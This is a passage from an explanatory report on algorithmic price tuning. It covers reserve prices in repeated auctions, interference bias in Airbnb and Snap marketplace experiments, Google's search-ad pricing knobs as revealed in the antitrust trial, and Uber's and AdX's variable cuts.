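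Kanoria and Nazerzadeh looked for a way to learn from bids without encouraging this. Their proof that a constant reserve is best for a seller who knows the distribution also requires the distribution to be regular, meaning that v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) rises with v. Here F(v) is the probability that a bidder's value is below v, and f(v) is the density of values at v. For values uniform between 0 and 1, the expression is 2v − 1, which reaches zero at the best reserve, 0.5. A constant reserve set at the best level earns the maximum single-auction revenue in every auction, and no scheme can earn more than that over many auctions.

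In their example, the items are either all low type, worth about 1 to a typical bidder, or all high type, worth about 3. The bidders know which, but the seller doesn't. The best reserve price would be about 0.80 for the low type and 2.32 for the high type. The seller can start at 0.80 and announce that the first bid above 3 will permanently raise the reserve to 2.32. Truthful bidders never bid above 3 for a low-type item, so such a bid shows that the items are high type.

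Someone who values a high-type item at more than 3 could hold back to keep the reserve low. But about half of the 20 bidders value the item that highly, so one of the others will probably trigger the increase within a few auctions anyway, and holding back gains her very little. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh calculated that a truthful bidder gives up at most 0.009 per auction she enters, compared with an average gain of 0.335. In a simulation of 6,800 auctions, the scheme earned 0.935 per auction, compared with 0.755 for the best constant reserve and 0.938 for a seller who knew the type from the start.

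This works because no single bidder controls what the seller learns, and the two types are far apart. It would fail with a lone bidder, like the woman in the ten auctions, because only her own bid could raise the reserve.

Drutsa (2019), in *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders*, proposed a method for bidders whose values never change. In each auction the seller offers one bidder a price and shuts out the others with reserves too high to meet. A bidder who refuses may be offered the same price several more times, so pretending it is too high makes her miss purchases she wants. The seller gradually drops bidders who don't seem to have the highest value. Drutsa proved that the seller's total shortfall, compared with charging the highest value every time, grows very slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of auctions. But the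 proof requires bidders to care less about later auctions than about the present one. In the single-bidder problem that his method builds on, a bidder who cares equally about present and later auctions can make any seller's shortfall grow in direct proportion to the number of auctions.

Bidders have less reason to manipulate reserves when they want to buy only once, as with used cars. But used cars are hard to set reserves for because each one is different and may never come up for auction again. Foster and Ødegaard (2026), in *Setting Optimal Reserve Prices Using Fine-Tuned Language Models*, estimated reserves from the wording of the listings. They further trained an existing language model on listings and bids from about 65,800 online car auctions held between 2014 and 2023. The model uses a new listing to estimate the upper part of the distribution of bidders' values, and a version of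 Myerson's formula then gives the reserve. They discarded the highest bid in each auction because the winner stops bidding when her last rival does and may have been willing to pay far more.

On the half of the data held back from training the language model, lowering reserves that were too high would have turned $266.7 million of bids into automatic sales, while raising those that were too low would have lost $101.0 million. The net gain of about $165.8 million is 14.6 per cent of what the auctions actually earned. These figures come from recalculating past auctions with the same bids, and they leave out what the extra cars were worth to the owners who would have kept them. The method needs no feedback loop, since it sets each reserve before the first bid arrives, but it would become part of one if the platform kept using the model's reserves and retraining it on the new results.

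### Why A/B tests mislead in marketplaces

An A/B test assumes that a change for one group does not affect the other. That is often false in a marketplace because the two groups compete for the same customers or goods, a problem researchers call interference.

Suppose a seaside town has 100 holiday cottages on a booking site, and 60 families want to come this week. They would all pay the site's current fee or a slightly higher one. If the site raised the fee on every cottage, it would still get 60 bookings and would earn more. Instead it tests the higher fee on 50 cottages chosen at random. The families see both fees on the same page, so they fill the 50 cheaper cottages first, and only ten book one of the others. The higher fee therefore appears to cut bookings by 80 per cent, and the site drops a change that would have made money.

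Airbnb measured this problem by comparing two ways of assigning guest fees in a single experiment. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which ran from March 16 to 21, 2019 and included 2,602,782 listings. Homes in the treated group had a higher guest fee than before, and homes in the control group had a lower one. The researchers first used records of which homes people viewed in the same session to group listings that guests were likely to compare into clusters of up to 1,000. In a quarter of the clusters, they assigned the higher or lower fee to each home separately. In the rest, every home in a cluster got the same fee, so most guests would not find a nearby alternative that was cheaper only because of the test.

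With separate assignment, the higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing, compared with 0.277 with assignment by cluster. So about 20 per cent of the first estimate came from interference, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. An operator relying on the simpler test would have overestimated the loss of bookings by about a quarter, and so could have set its fee too low.

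The true bias is probably larger, because guests can still compare homes in different clusters. Holtz and colleagues also found signs that the bias was larger where homes outnumbered guests (29 per cent, against 12 per cent where homes were scarce), as in the seaside town. If nearly every home fills, guests have little chance to switch to a cheaper one. But the difference between the two wasn't statistically significant, even with more than two million listings.

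The interference more likely came from guests comparing homes than from hosts copying each other's prices. Hosts could have caused some of it, but that seems unlikely, since only about a fifth of them had looked at another listing in their own area during the month before the test.

Interference can even occur inside a single auction if each bidder has a personal reserve. Suppose A bids $10 with a reserve of $12, and B bids $6 with a reserve of $5. The platform can find the highest bidder first and then check that bidder's reserve, so A fails and there is no sale. *A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices* (Paes Leme, Pál and Vassilvitskii, 2016) calls this the lazy version. In the eager version, the platform first removes everyone who misses their reserve, so B wins and pays $5. The paper shows that lazy reserves are easy to test, while simple A/B tests of eager reserves lead to wrong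 conclusions. Under the lazy rule, only the top bidder's reserve affects an auction's revenue. Under the eager rule, the cost of turning A away depends on B's reserve, so testing one reserve doesn't show what will happen when both change.

### Better tests and their costs

Grouping similar listings reduces the bias but also the precision, because it leaves fewer independent units to compare. In the Airbnb experiment, nearly two million listings became 5,960 clusters. *Understanding Guest Preferences and Optimizing Two-sided Marketplaces* (2026), which uses Airbnb as its example, notes that price tests also lose precision because Airbnb doesn't set its hosts' prices and most guests book rarely, which leaves little variation to study. The paper therefore recommends also studying ordinary price differences between listings and over time, although these were not assigned at random.

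A platform can also switch the whole marketplace back and forth between the old and new rules, so that everyone faces the same rule at any one time. This suits markets where people decide quickly, such as ride-hailing. Holtz and colleagues thought it a poor fit for Airbnb, where a guest may look at homes under one rule and book under another the following week.

A simpler choice is which side of the market to randomise. Platforms often choose the side with more participants because it seems to provide more data. Johari and Murthy (2026), in *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments*, argue for randomising the scarcer side. In the seaside town, that means assigning the 60 families instead of the 100 cottages. Thirty families see the higher fee on every cottage, the other thirty see the lower fee, all 60 book, and the test correctly finds no effect. Randomising the larger side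 doesn't give much more information either, because there can't be more bookings than families. Johari and Murthy proved this for very large markets in which one side far outnumbers the other, customers arrive one at a time, and each listing takes one booking. Their proof also assumes that customers don't crowd onto a few favourite listings. To use the approach, a platform must be able to show different guests different fees for the same home, which it may not want to do.

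When neither guests nor listings are clearly scarce, a platform can randomise both and apply the change only when a treated guest views a treated listing. The usual calculation then compares these pairs with all the others. Chawla and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Double Diagonal Estimator*, propose comparing them with pairs in which both sides are untreated, and using the mixed pairs to correct for competition. In their model, when the change has a small effect, the usual calculation overestimates it and theirs underestimates it. The true effect would then lie between the two estimates, and an operator could compute both from the same experiment. Their estimate is closer as long as guests find not booking no more than about twice as attractive as the homes on offer. They tested the method only on simulated markets.

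The most thorough way to remove interference is to split the marketplace into smaller ones, so that treated buyers meet only treated sellers. But the split itself can change behaviour. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Price of Isolation*, using a short-video service at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, where creators supply videos to viewers. They varied only how many creators each group of viewers could see. For a group containing 10 per cent of viewers, cutting the pool from 70 to 10 per cent of all creators reduced the time spent on new, unfamiliar videos by 12.3 per cent. For a group with 2 per cent of viewers and 2 per cent of creators, the reduction was 29.8 per cent.

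Effects on viewing as a whole were about a tenth as large. But companies run these experiments to see how new creators and videos do, so the loss affects the result they most want to measure. Shen and colleagues attribute it to the smaller catalogue, where the best available video is usually a worse match for the viewer. Growth may not solve the problem, because their model predicts the same proportional loss at any platform size if a few videos suit each viewer far better than the rest.

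Separating buyers and sellers is also not enough when an A/B test compares algorithms that learn from the same data. Suppose one recommendation algorithm always shows the product that has sold best so far, while another sometimes tries less familiar products. On its own, the first can get stuck on a mediocre product because a better one started slowly. When the two share sales records, the first benefits from the other's trials without losing any sales to them, so it looks better in the test. If the platform then releases it to everyone, the trials stop and sales suffer.

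Li and colleagues proved that this reversal can happen in a simple model of such algorithms. But the test still picks the better algorithm when the other is worse because it tries too many unfamiliar products. They suggest using the gradual release to tell the two cases apart. As a platform raises the apparent winner's share of traffic from 10 per cent to 50 and then 90, total sales should rise. If they fall, the platform has probably chosen the wrong algorithm.

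## What did Google's search advertising auction do when it was tuned?

Companies seldom publish how they tune their prices, but the US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google, and the trial made many of its internal documents about its search auction public. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements it sells alongside search results. His findings of fact include a long account of how Google changed its advertising auction. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* quotes his conclusion that the company "in fact has profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level".

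At the hearings that led to the 2025 judgment, Jerry Dischler, a senior manager in Google's advertising business, said the company ran roughly a thousand experiments on search ads a year, according to slides from the U.S. Department of Justice. About a fifth of them involved the auction, and Google adopted only a fraction of those.

Some of the evidence below comes from slides the government's lawyers picked for their closing argument, so it leans towards the passages that hurt Google most. The longer documents are more mixed.

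### How Google scores an advertisement

Advertisers pay Google only when somebody clicks on their search ad, as Dischler confirmed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Sealed Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 5* (2023). A high bid on an ad that nobody clicks earns nothing, so the software gives each ad a score that takes account of the chance of a click. Adam Juda, a Google vice president, confirmed the formula in October 2023, according to the court's *Transcript of Bench Trial Proceedings* (2023):

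score = bid × predicted click rate − cost of showing the ad

The predicted click rate is the software's estimate of the chance that the searcher will click. The last term accounts for people learning to ignore ads after repeatedly seeing poor ones, a habit Google's staff call blindness. An ad likely to encourage this habit needs a higher bid to earn the same score. Staff call the score the ad's long-term value.

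In the first section's example, florist A bids $2 a click and gets 2 clicks in every 100 searches, and florist B bids $1 and gets 5. If showing either ad costs $1 per 100 searches in lost future attention, A scores 3 and B scores 4, so B wins. The winner again pays just enough to match the runner-up's score, according to Google's June 2018 slide deck *Adventures in Pricing*. B still pays 80 cents a click, because the cost is the same for both ads and cancels out. If A had not bid, B would have paid 20 cents, the bid at which its own score falls to zero.

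That 20 cents works as a reserve price, but unlike the reserve that Myerson's formula gives, it depends on how much the ad reduces people's willingness to look at ads and not at all on what florists would pay. The deck lists this as a problem. Reserves were generally lower than the prices competition produced, so Google collected little where few advertisers competed. The presenters concluded, "We need pricing mechanisms with pricing knobs."

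### Squashing, format pricing and the randomised auction

A pricing knob is a setting that staff adjust to change prices. Mehta's findings describe three such knobs: squashing, format pricing and a randomised version of the second-price auction.

Squashing narrows the gap between the predicted click rates in an auction by moving the lower rates part of the way towards the highest one. The next table uses invented numbers and leaves out the cost of showing an ad. The florists' bids and the searchers' behaviour stay the same throughout, and the only change is how far the software moves A's predicted click rate towards B's.

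| Distance moved | A's rate in the formula | A's score | B's score | Winner | Price per click | Revenue per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 4.0 | 5 | B | $0.80 | $40 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 4.6 | 5 | B | $0.92 | $46 |
| 15% | 2.45 | 4.9 | 5 | B | $0.98 | $49 |
| 25% | 2.75 | 5.5 | 5 | A | $1.82 | $36 |

In the second and third rows, B keeps the place and gets the same clicks but pays more for each, because the formula treats A as a stronger rival than it is. In the last row, the software has moved A's rate too far, and A takes the place. Clicks fall from 50 to 20 per 1,000 searches and revenue falls too, as with the square-root rule in the first section. An operator tuning this one auction for revenue would stop just short of one sixth of the way, where the florists change places.

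Google could not choose the right amount of squashing for each auction, because the same amount applied to many at once. It accepted worse rankings in some auctions in return for higher prices in others. According to the court's *U.S.A. et al v. Google LLC* (2024), the government's lawyers, in their closing argument, quoted Google staff as describing squashing, introduced in 2014, as ranking ads "suboptimally in exchange for more revenue".

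Squashing can also lower a price. If A had bid $3, it would have won without squashing, with a score of 6 against 5, and paid $2.50 a click. Moving its rate 10 per cent of the way towards B's raises its score to 6.9, so it needs to pay only $2.17 to match B. The 2018 deck works through both cases and describes a project called Potiron, which set squashing separately for different kinds of search, using a Google service that sorts searches into about 23 million clusters. Staff wanted to squash harder where doing so would lose few clicks and more gently where it would lose many.

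Format pricing applies to the extras that make an ad larger, such as a phone number or links to specific pages of a shop's website. Adding these extras lowered an ad's score, so an advertiser had to bid more to keep them. Suppose florist B needs 80 cents to hold its place, but the software shows its extra links only at bids of 95 cents or more. B bids $1, so it gets the links and pays 95 cents for every click, including clicks it would have had without the links. The operator can raise the 95-cent minimum even if no rival bids more. But B can avoid the extra charge by removing its links, and Google's staff wanted a method that advertisers could not escape this way.

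Google's *Randomization we can explain to advertisers*, written in January 2018 and published as a trial exhibit in 2023, sets out the requirements for a new mechanism. It had to seem fair and logical to advertisers and be easy to tune, with the ability to raise prices "in small increments over time", which the document calls "inflation" for short.

Google launched the randomised auction in 2019. When two ads have similar scores, the software sometimes swaps them. Suppose it does so in one search out of five whenever the scores are less than 1.5 apart. Florist B, with 5 against A's 4, now loses its place in a fifth of searches. If B raises its bid to $1.10, its score rises to 5.5 and the swaps stop. The higher bid improves its chance of being shown, whereas in an ordinary second-price auction a florist that was already winning would gain nothing by bidding more. The operator can adjust how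 close the scores must be and how often the swap happens, and it no longer needs the ad to carry any extras.

### Finding out how much of an increase would last

If Google raised prices, some advertisers would lower their bids, so the lasting revenue gain would be smaller than the gain in the first few days. To measure the difference, Google ran an experiment called Gamma Yellow, in which it charged 15 per cent of advertisers sharply higher format prices for six weeks. About half of the initial revenue gain lasted.

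Staff called the share of a price increase that lasted "stickage". Michael Whinston, an MIT economist who testified for the government, explained that with 50 per cent stickage, a 10 per cent price increase would raise Google's revenue by 5 per cent, in a passage quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Closing Statement*. Advertisers cut back, but not enough to make the increase unprofitable.

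Google's staff worried that six weeks might be too short to measure how advertisers with annual budgets respond, and later compared the result with a longer experiment. A 2019 document quoted in the same slides describes the longer experiment as reassuring, because advertisers' long-run response to a detectable price increase matched their response over six weeks.

Interference distorted the fee tests for holiday homes, and it was a problem here too. Advertisers compete, so raising the price for one changes the auction for its rivals. The 2018 deck describes a solution much like Airbnb's. Staff divided searches into small markets so that most competition between advertisers happened within a single market, and randomly assigned whole markets to the old or the new pricing. They left the change in place for several weeks, then fitted a model to predict how advertisers would respond to price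 increases of different sizes.

The deck also compares how five pricing changes spread their increases. The court examined two of these changes, Kabocha and Momiji, along with Gamma Yellow.

| Pricing change | Share of spending with price changes above 12.5% | Share of revenue gain from those advertisers | Share of spending with price changes above 25% | Share of revenue gain from those advertisers |
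|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momiji | 13.4% | 21% | 0.57% | 1% |
| Kabocha | 3.5% | 20% | 1.2% | 5% |
| Potiron | 4% | 31% | 2% | 18% |
| Gamma Yellow | 4% | 45% | 2% | 31% |
| Sapporo | 1.54% | 90% | 0.92% | 85% |

Staff read the spending columns as a measure of risk and the revenue columns as a measure of how well the gain would last. Momiji raised prices moderately for many advertisers, and hardly any of its gain came from steep increases. Nearly all of Sapporo's gain came from less than 2 per cent of spending. Such a change puts fewer advertisers at risk, but most of the gain is lost if those few leave.

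Dischler testified that some launches had raised prices by 5 per cent for the typical advertiser, and that increases of this size usually raised revenue. He also agreed that Google may have raised prices by 10 per cent for some searches, and had no reason to doubt a colleague's estimate that a 15 per cent increase would be profitable.

### The 20 per cent objective

The experiments show that raising prices was profitable. Google's staff also had a reason to keep raising them, because revenue from search ads was supposed to grow by about 20 per cent a year. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, agreed in court that the search ads team had consistently met this target between 2010 and 2018. Growth in the number of searches was contributing less and less, so more of the increase had to come from revenue per search.

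Google's *Why Leaning on AQ … is a Fragile Strategy*, a memo from November 2018 published as an exhibit in 2023, argues that Ads Quality (AQ), the team that tuned the auction, could not keep delivering the overwhelming majority of the objective beyond 2019. It describes limits on each possible source of growth. Loosening the match between searches and keywords had added less than 2 per cent in 2018 and had made some advertisers anxious. The share of clicks going to ads was already high, which left limited room for growth. In the auction itself, the general belief was that there was "more juice in getting prices right (higher)" than in choosing better ads to show, but growth from raising prices was also finite because advertisers won back half of each increase.

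The same memo shows that the team did not simply maximise the revenue measured in A/B tests. It often counted only half of the measured gain from a price increase towards its target, to allow for advertisers cutting back. It took off another 20 per cent for the effects of advertisers' limited budgets. The author complained that these deductions had grown over the years, making the same 20 per cent target harder to reach. Staff also adjusted some changes until they lost revenue, because they had decided that prices per click were rising too much.

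In early 2019 Google looked likely to miss its revenue target for the quarter. On February 5, Dischler emailed the heads of the search, ads and browser teams. The Justice Department published the email as *Search revenue code yellow* (2019). A code yellow is an internal alarm that gives a problem priority over other work. Dischler wrote that daily revenue had been weak and that the year's "revenue launches" were running slightly later than the year before. Mehta found that Google turned to pricing launches when its targets were at risk.

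Google normally kept its search engineers apart from its advertising staff so that advertising revenue would not influence search results. The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023) reports that the head of search at the time warned colleagues that month that his staff were becoming "too involved with ads", and that this was bad for both the search engine and Google as a whole. In May, Dischler wrote to a colleague that the stock market would punish the company if it missed the plan again, and that his team was "shaking the cushions on launches". Asked in court whether this meant finding more revenue, he answered that he had wanted to "get creative so that we could try to make our quarter".

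The revenue shortfall was a reason Google changed the auction's rules. A market price might also rise in a quarter when the seller needs money, but only by coincidence.

### Why advertisers did not notice

Google's staff knew that auction prices fluctuated even when nobody changed a setting. According to notes from a 2017 meeting, quoted in the government's closing slides, about half of advertisers' spending already saw price changes of more than 10 per cent from one week to the next. Staff concluded that a 10 per cent increase was safe, adding that they had launched increases of 15 per cent "and heard nothing", and that Gamma Yellow had raised ad prices on mobile phones by 20 per cent on average. Mehta found that Google tried to raise prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for ordinary fluctuation.

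Five successive increases of 5 per cent raise a price by nearly 28 per cent, even though each one would be lost among the usual weekly changes. According to the government's slides, Google's price per click more than doubled between 2013 and 2021. A doubling over eight years is an increase of about 9 per cent a year. Many things besides the pricing knobs pushed prices up over that time, including new competitors for the same searches and ads that brought in more customers, and an advertiser could not have separated these causes by looking at its own bill.

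When Google asked advertisers why their costs had changed, most blamed their own decisions, their competitors or the season, rather than a change in the auction's rules. But another study, mentioned in the 2019 document on the long experiment, found that advertisers did detect price increases and react to them within weeks.

According to *Randomization we can explain to advertisers*, Google used to tell advertisers that they paid the minimum needed to beat the runner-up. It then changed the wording to say that the price depended on their competition and on the Ad Rank thresholds. The document explains that the new wording left Google free to do things such as "config pricing". It also lists as a requirement for the randomised auction that Google should not have to say "we randomize", because that would look bad. One employee commented that the explanation would be well received if Google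 described an auction that gave the most clicks to the highest-ranked advertiser, and badly received if he had to say that it switched ads off at random when bids were too low.

Advertisers could see a quality score from 1 to 10 for each keyword, but Juda testified that it was a diagnostic aid and that the auction didn't use it. One advertiser, HomeAdvisor, complained that dealing with Google was like facing a sumo wrestler in the dark. Kinshuk Jerath, a marketing professor who testified for the government, called the ranking formula a "black box" in slides published by the U.S. Department of Justice, because advertisers could see neither how Google calculated Ad Rank nor the Ad Rank of their own ads.

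Some of this secrecy has an innocent explanation, because publishing a scoring formula makes it easier to manipulate. But concern about manipulation does not explain why staff kept price increases within normal weekly variation, or why they replaced an accurate description of the price with a vaguer one.

### Google's account of the increases

Google's lawyers argued that prices had risen because the ads had improved. In the court's *USA v Google* (2024), a transcript of closing arguments, the government's side lists "quality-adjusted pricing" first among Google's explanations. By this reasoning, a florist who pays 50 per cent more for a click is better off if the click is twice as likely to lead to a sale. Similarly, when a lawyer suggested that Juda's team sometimes tried to raise prices, Juda said he would describe it more as "coming up with better prices or more fair prices", with the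 new prices higher than the old ones. According to PYMNTS's *Google faces grilling over alleged unfair ad practices in antitrust trial*, he also denied that Google directly affected pricing through tuning, although he agreed elsewhere in his testimony that tuning could affect prices.

Google defended the randomised auction as a way to give smaller advertisers more chances. This is plausible, because under the ordinary rule florist A never appears as long as B scores higher, whereas with random swaps A appears in a fifth of searches. The argument also predates the trial. The slides attached to *AQER Notes* (Wang, 2019), an email summarising an internal review of the launch that October, list avoiding a "winner takes all" problem and a "great pricing range" among the new auction's good properties.

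Mehta doubted parts of this account. The quality argument best explains the general rise in prices over ten years, when Google did improve its predictions and its ads. It cannot explain the lasting revenue from Gamma Yellow, because that experiment raised prices without changing the ads. According to the pricing deck, the mechanisms it covers were also "specifically designed to extract value from advertisers", not to increase clicks or serve users.

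When staff reviewed the randomised auction in 2019, one was asked whether it led to better quality and answered that he hadn't seen that it did. A colleague said it had an indirect benefit, because showing ads in unusual positions would help the software learn how much of an ad's success came from the ad and how much from its place on the page.

The court also relied on the lack of any check from competitors on Google's prices. Google told the government that it did not regularly compare its prices with those of other ad sellers, and Juda could not think of anyone at the company who had analysed the prices of search ads on Bing, its main rival. Raghavan had noticed this gap on New Year's Day 2019, when he commented on *How should AQ think about Pricing?*, a Google strategy document from January 2018 that was published as an exhibit in 2023. He asked why it treated pricing as a game between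 Google and the advertiser when Google's competitors were a third player.

Google argued that, legally, having pricing knobs doesn't make a company a monopolist. This is true but incomplete, since Yahoo also tuned its reserve prices. The knobs showed the court how Google raised prices, but the evidence that mattered for monopoly was that advertisers mostly kept paying them.

This evidence doesn't show how much of the price increase since 2013 came from tuning, and no published experiment separates the effect of tuning from that of competition among advertisers or better ads. Google's expert, the economist Mark Israel, agreed that prices had risen on average but noted that the answer depends on which price index is used.

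### The company's aims and the software's

The documents are good evidence that people at Google wanted revenue to grow by a set amount, partly through higher prices, without advertisers leaving or complaining. But the January 2018 strategy document shows that Google was less sure of its direction than the phrase "pricing knobs" suggests.

The document separated "intentional" pricing, through squashing, formats and reserves, from "incidental" pricing, the price changes that came with most launches that improved ads in some other way. A prettier ad that drew more clicks, for instance, could put more price pressure on the advertiser above it. These effects accumulated through the year in what the document calls a semi-controlled, semi-organic way, and the writers feared unintentionally upsetting advertisers. One comment noted that prices would change even if Google did nothing, because advertisers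 came and went. Another blamed the approval process, because managers liked launches that raised revenue per search. So prices could have climbed for years without anyone setting out to raise them, because changes that brought in money were more likely to pass.

The writers feared two responses to higher prices. Advertisers might lower their bids until their returns recovered. Google could see this quickly and treat the lost revenue as the cost of finding out. Or advertisers might lose faith in search ads and move their budgets elsewhere, perhaps months later, and be hard to win back. Google had a model of how people respond over the long term to seeing more ads, but none of how advertisers respond over the long term to higher prices.

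Staff also disagreed about what price they were aiming for. Juda asked how they would know when they had found the right relationship between clicks and cost. One colleague saw no way to describe the best end state and thought they could only judge whether each change was good or bad. Another replied that the right curve was the one where no small change would increase total revenue across all advertisers. When an employee asked in 2019 what a "fair" price was, the answer was that the team avoided the word because it was too subjective.

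For each search, the auction software used the bids, the predicted click rates, the cost of showing each ad and the current settings to calculate a ranking and a price. Mehta asked Juda whether any variable in the algorithm accounted for the cost of advertising on other platforms, and Juda could not think of one. The revenue target was not an input to the score either. After Dischler declared the code yellow, the auction kept charging advertisers by the same formula until someone launched a change.

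The system that predicted clicks improved by learning from which ads people clicked on, and staff mentioned reserves that they "train", meaning that software estimated them from data. By 2018 the team was also testing a method called stateful pricing, which would use room for a price increase in one auction to raise the price in another. That would make each auction depend on others, unlike the second-price auctions described earlier. But staff judged price changes against revenue through experiments, review meetings and managers' approvals, using software to measure the results.

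Google's own bidding software was the source of some of the strongest automatic resistance to higher prices. Many advertisers let the software bid for them and give it a target, such as spending no more than $30 for each sale. When clicks become more expensive, it lowers the bids to keep to the target. The 2018 memo on the 20 per cent objective lists this among the obstacles to raising prices, but concedes that such bidding might be good for advertisers in the long run.

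## How do platforms adjust fares, fees and retail prices?

Google's advertisers chose their own bids, but a passenger offered a fare, a driver offered work or a shopper buying eggs can usually only accept or decline. Companies adjust these prices too, but less public information is available about them than about Google's search auction.

The closest parallel is another search auction, in which Amazon sells places in its product search results to brands and sellers. In August 2026, 22 states and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law, sued Amazon. They allege that for seven years it charged winners their full bid instead of the second-price amount, according to *The FTC says Amazon charged advertisers the wrong price* (Stanciuc, 2026). Advertisers who bid their true value because they expected second-price rules would have gained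 nothing. Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%* describes a later allegation that Amazon secretly raised ad prices by as much as 250 per cent to bring in another $87 million.

Amazon (2026) replied that the average cost per click on its main search ads stayed flat after inflation from 2019 to 2024, while a growing share of clicks led to a sale. It added that advertisers base their bids on results, regardless of what they have read about the auction. That is a fair point about advertisers who track their sales closely, but a flat average doesn't rule out overcharging, since prices might otherwise have fallen. No court has decided the case.

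### Ride-hailing fares and driver pay

When people in one area want more rides than nearby drivers can provide, a ride-hailing app temporarily raises the fare, which is called surge pricing. Originally, the app calculated a normal fare from time and distance and multiplied it by a number such as 1.5. A £20 trip then cost £30, and if the company kept 25 per cent, the driver got £22.50 instead of £15. The higher fare leads some passengers to wait or take the bus and some drivers to head for the area, so fewer people are left without a car.

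A formula sets the fare from the balance of ride requests and free drivers, so a surge by itself is an adjustment within the rules and does not count as tuning.

Economists have found benefits from surge pricing. Jonathan Hall, Cory Kendrick and Chris Nosko, the first two of whom worked for Uber, studied a New Year's Eve when a technical fault switched off surge pricing in New York for 26 minutes. Waits grew longer, and far fewer requests ended in a trip. Juan Camilo Castillo, in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, used Uber data from Houston to estimate what would happen if fares ignored local demand. He concluded that riders as a group gain from surge pricing and that drivers lose a little. The New Year's Eve study covers only one night of extreme demand, and Castillo's estimates depend on a model of how riders and drivers respond.

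With upfront pricing, the app quotes the passenger a price before the trip and offers the driver a separately calculated payment, so both the fare and the company's cut can differ on every journey. Uber introduced such a system, which it calls dynamic pricing, in London in early 2023 and across the UK by that summer. Before then, it took a fixed share of each fare, first 20 per cent and later 25 per cent.

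*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), by Binns, Stein and colleagues at the University of Oxford, examined the change using Uber's own records. British law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers use this right, collected the files of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers matched payments to trips by timestamp and worked out how Uber and the driver had split each fare.

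They measured pay using two definitions of working time. A British employment tribunal had ruled that drivers are working whenever they are logged in and ready to accept a trip, while Uber counts only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |
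| Uber's median cut | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's mean cut | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's takings after driver pay, per hour of trips | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. They are adjusted for inflation, but costs such as fuel and insurance have not been subtracted. The last row compares January 2020 to February 2022, which includes the pandemic, with March 2023 to October 2024. The researchers had no usable figures on Uber's cut for the year in between, because the fare field in Uber's files stopped showing what the passenger paid.

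Drivers' hourly pay fell by 14 per cent if waiting time counts as work, but by 3 per cent if it doesn't, so most of the fall came from longer waits between trips. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recruited many more drivers, which would lengthen waits under any pricing formula. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

The change in Uber's share is easier to connect to the pricing system, because a fixed percentage can't vary from trip to trip. After the change, drivers often got only 50 to 60 per cent of the fare. On some trips they got more than the passenger paid.

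Uber's average cut per trip could stay at 25 per cent while its takings rose, because it kept a larger share of the more expensive fares. Suppose one passenger pays £10 and another £30. If Uber takes 25 per cent of each fare, it keeps £10. If it takes 10 per cent of the first and 40 per cent of the second, its average cut is still 25 per cent, but it keeps £13.

Drivers also lost the ability to judge what a trip should pay. The researchers trained a statistical model on each year's trips and tested it on the next year's. The model trained on 2021 predicted pay in 2022 well, but the one trained on 2022 failed completely in 2023. The one trained on 2023 worked well again in 2024. Pay therefore still followed a pattern, but the pattern had changed, and a driver has only her own trips to learn the new one from.

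Binns and colleagues did not claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall in hourly pay. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers all changed over the same period. Their volunteers had also signed up with a drivers' campaign group, so they may have had more complaints than most drivers. A smaller American project, *FairFare* (2025), collected 76,625 rides from 45 drivers and found that platforms took an average of 30 per cent, but the rides date from 2017 to 2024 and span several pricing systems.

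Uber rejected the Oxford findings, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). In a reply quoted by GPA's *[UK] Uber drivers' earnings cut after changes to 'dynamic pricing' algorithm*, the company said it was proud that thousands of drivers choose to work on the app while passenger demand grows. Earlier that year, it had answered press reports that it was taking cuts as high as 47 per cent by pointing to weekly averages and saying that its share had been stable for years. The unchanged mean supports that claim, and the higher takings per hour are consistent with it, but they show that a driver can learn little from a stable average. Uber also calculates its share differently, leaving out discounts to passengers and charges such as road tolls, which Binns and colleagues could not match to particular trips.

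It is clearer what Uber changed than what it tries to maximise. The factors it has published include the place, the time and the chance that the driver or passenger will cancel. In a February 2024 call with investors, its chief executive described aiming for "the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, interprets dynamic pay as continual probing of what workers will accept. That would be a tuning loop with acceptance as its signal, but the trip records don't show which results Uber measures, which it rewards or who approves a change. Uber acknowledges on its website that it may test prices in ways it does not describe.

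### The cut on Google's advertising exchange

Google also varied its cut outside search, on an ad exchange called AdX where websites auction advertising space. It also supplies the software that many of these websites use to choose between offers. In April 2025, a federal court in Virginia ruled in *United States v. Google LLC*, a separate case from the search case that Judge Mehta decided, that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for both products and unlawfully tied them together. The court rejected a third claim, about networks that buy space for advertisers.

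To reduce their dependence on Google, websites had started collecting bids from rival exchanges first, a practice called header bidding. They entered the best bid in Google's software as the price to beat. AdX could therefore see that bid before making its own, an advantage known as Last Look.

Google then added what it called dynamic revenue share. AdX normally kept about 20 per cent of what an advertiser paid, but it now took 15 per cent or less where rivals had made strong offers and 25 per cent or more where they had not. Websites compare offers after fees, so a smaller cut makes AdX's offer more attractive.

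Suppose an advertiser on AdX bids $10 in each of two auctions and pays its bid if it wins. The best rival offer would give the website $8.20 in the first auction and $5 in the second.

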